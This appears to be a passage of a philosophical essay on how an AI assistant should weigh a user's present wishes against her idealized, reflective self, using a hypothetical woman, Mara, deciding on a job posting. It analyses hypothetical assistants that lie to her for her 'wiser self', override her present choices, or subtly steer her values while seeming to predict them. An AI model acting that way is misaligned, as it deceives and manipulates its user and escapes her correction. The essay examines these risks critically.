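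If Mara wants to spend less time working and more with friends, her assistant could remind her of this when the posting arrives. Her request for a plan that she would endorse after long thought is harder to classify. She consented, in a sense, when she authorized the assistant to follow her wiser self, but she did not know which goals that self would have, and she may withdraw her consent when she finds out. Laukkonen and colleagues want people to *retain* the capacity to decide, which suggests that the assistant should let her withdraw it.

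In "Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws", Kazeev and Phan (2026) also reject people's immediate preferences as a standard. They call coherent extrapolated volition "volitional all the way down" because it still makes correctness depend on what people would want. They propose a fixed floor instead. An AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, within limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that people's wishes cannot override.

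This matters if the idealized Mara would approve of deceiving the actual one. Suppose the assistant could get Mara to decline the posting by telling her, falsely, that people who take it rarely keep their friends. The wiser Mara might be grateful for the lie. An assistant that followed the wiser Mara would then tell it, but Kazeev and Phan rule it out no matter how good the outcome would be. Their rule is also easier to check, because an auditor can determine whether a statement about the posting is false without knowing what Mara would think in a thousand years.

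The floor does not determine whether Mara should go. Kazeev and Phan accept that people can legitimately disagree about values, such as individualism versus collectivism, and want an AI to present the range of reasonable views. Independence versus family life seems to be another such disagreement. They also judge competence by the user's own goal, but Mara has not settled on one.

Anthropic's constitution uses endorsement on reflection, but for a narrower purpose than Mara's. Askell and colleagues apply the phrase to a user's reliance on Claude, and do not say that Claude may overrule a user because she would later approve. They want Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to avoid assuming too much about what someone "really" wants, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can say so but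 should still try to fix it her way.

An assistant that followed these passages would probably tell Mara that her two instructions conflict and ask which she meant. It could mention its concerns about the posting, but if she still wanted to go, it would accept the offer.

### One request, four policies

The assistant could respond to the offer in four ways. The risks of each depend on whether the idealized Mara is the same principal as Mara, meaning that the idealized Mara's judgment has the standing to count as Mara's own.

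| Policy | If the idealized self is the same principal | If she is not |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the present Mara | Mara gets what she asked for and loses what she would have wanted | Mara's choice stands, along with any false beliefs behind it |
| Obey the predicted self | Mara has to live a life whose point she cannot yet see | The assistant acts against its principal on behalf of somebody else |
| Tell Mara the prediction and let her decide | Mara may reject good advice because it sounds alien | Mara may mistake somebody else's wish for the truth about herself |
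| Help Mara reflect in steps she can stop | Mara may stop too early or run out of time | Mara may approve every step and still become somebody else |

**Obeying the present Mara** is the simplest policy, but Yudkowsky thinks it can be a terrible one. He imagines a genie that warns Fred about a dangerous wish, then grants it when Fred tells it to stop talking back. He sees little moral difference between that and murder. The posting is not nearly so dangerous, and most of us would want a travel agent to book the flight we asked for. But obedience doesn't preserve the present Mara either, because five years of constant travel will change her. If the assistant keeps serving the wishes she had at thirty-two, it may end up like the AI that kept pushing Derek to write poetry after he had come to hate it.

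**Obeying the predicted self** makes sense only if the prediction is correct and the idealized self has standing. Suppose the assistant is 70 percent sure that the idealized Mara would decline. If she would, the assistant thinks there is a 60 percent chance that such a self has the standing to speak for Mara. The chance that it should decline is then

0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

If mistakes in either direction would be equally bad, the AI should accept the posting, even though it thinks each part of the case for declining is more likely true than false. (This is a simplification, because standing may depend partly on what Mara decides, and then it is not just a fact to estimate.) When a person is about to drink petrol that she thinks is gin, both probabilities are close to 1. They fall as the predicted change in her values grows, because larger changes are harder to predict and leave more doubt about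 whether the resulting judgment is hers.

This policy would also remove the best check on the assistant. If the assistant attributed Mara's protests to ignorance that reflection would cure, nothing she said could show that its prediction was wrong. Even if the idealized Mara were the same principal, the actual Mara would have to turn down the job and raise the child with the wants she has now.

Telling Mara the prediction respects her more, but Yudkowsky has two reasons to worry about it. First, people find even good changes shocking. Many Americans in 1800, including some who wanted to abolish slavery, would have been horrified by the America of 2000. So if the prediction repels Mara, her reaction is only weak evidence that the prediction is wrong. Second, she might stop thinking for herself. Yudkowsky believes that an AI that argued with humanity, or even displayed its reasoning, would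 do harm, because people should invent their own philosophies instead of asking their extrapolated volitions for answers.

That seems too cautious for an assistant advising one woman about a job, since she couldn't correct a prediction it hid from her. The assistant could reduce the danger by separating the facts behind its prediction from the changes it expects in her values. She can check a claim like "You would decline because the company rarely lets people leave the posting early." But "You would decline because you would care less about traveling" predicts a change in her values, and she can reasonably ask why she should act on it now. If the prediction rests mostly on facts, telling her those facts may end the disagreement.

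**Helping Mara reflect** could begin with a call to her employer to ask whether she could leave after a year. She might then talk to two people who took a similar posting and two who turned one down, and spend a weekend looking after a friend's baby. She could stop after any of these steps and give her answer. This approach suits disagreements at a medium distance, where the idealized Mara has reasons that would take time to explain. It wastes time at a short distance, as in Fred's case, because he can simply be told which box holds the diamond.

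If the idealized Mara is the same principal, the right to stop has a drawback, because Mara might find the weekend upsetting and give up just before she understood why anyone would want a child. If the idealized Mara is somebody else, the right to stop may not protect Mara enough, since she could approve each step and still gradually drift. A friend who compared her views with what she had written down at the start could at least notice a change that Mara had missed.

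### The guide shapes the result

In the third and fourth policies, Mara makes the decision, but the assistant chooses what to tell her and in what order. This raises what Lang calls the Interference Problem, that an advisor may influence a person's values while trying to describe or extrapolate them. People tend to give machines too much authority, so Mara may accept a false claim about herself and then make it true. Lang thinks the risk is greatest for people who consult the advisor constantly, are easily impressed, or have few others to talk to.

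Suppose Mara is undecided about having a child. Whether the assistant tells her that she will come to want one or that she won't, there is a 70 percent chance that its prediction will come true. A company that tested the assistant by comparing its predictions with what users later wanted would find it equally accurate whichever prediction it made, and could mistake its influence on users for an ability to foresee what they would want.

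The assistant could influence what Mara wants without making a prediction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She becomes frustrated only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer, and the conversation leads her to want to be a painter. Brown does not think this makes the desire inauthentic, because people often come to understand themselves through others' advice. But a different question might have led her to want something else. Mara's assistant could ask whether she has ever imagined teaching a child to swim, or a year in which nobody needed her. Both are fair questions, but the one it asks first may affect what she comes to want.

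Lang replies that advertisers, friends and social media already influence us, often without our consent, and that an advisor with no influence would be useless. He suggests that advisors should by default use plain text and state facts in the way that biases the user least. Brown similarly wants people to be able to control recommendations and understand why they receive them. These precautions are sensible, but while a friend who pushes Mara toward motherhood has to compete with her other friends, an assistant that plans her week, finds her reading and interprets her doubts may have much less competition.

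Before she begins, the assistant could test some of its own influence by predicting where she would end up if she read the same material in several different orders, or talked to different people first. If nearly all the predictions matched, the order would probably not matter much. If half ended with the posting and half with a child, the assistant should tell her, because its choice of a first step might decide the answer. This test would not detect a bias that affected every prediction, such as a habit of describing family life more warmly than solitude.

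The constitution's test for acceptable reliance has a similar weakness. If the assistant has guided Mara's thinking for months, she may endorse her reliance on it partly because of that guidance. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care that people who rely on it for emotional support have other support in their lives. Mara would need other support for her thinking too. Her sister might be a worse forecaster than the assistant, but she knew Mara before the reflection began and could tell her if Mara was starting to sound like someone else.
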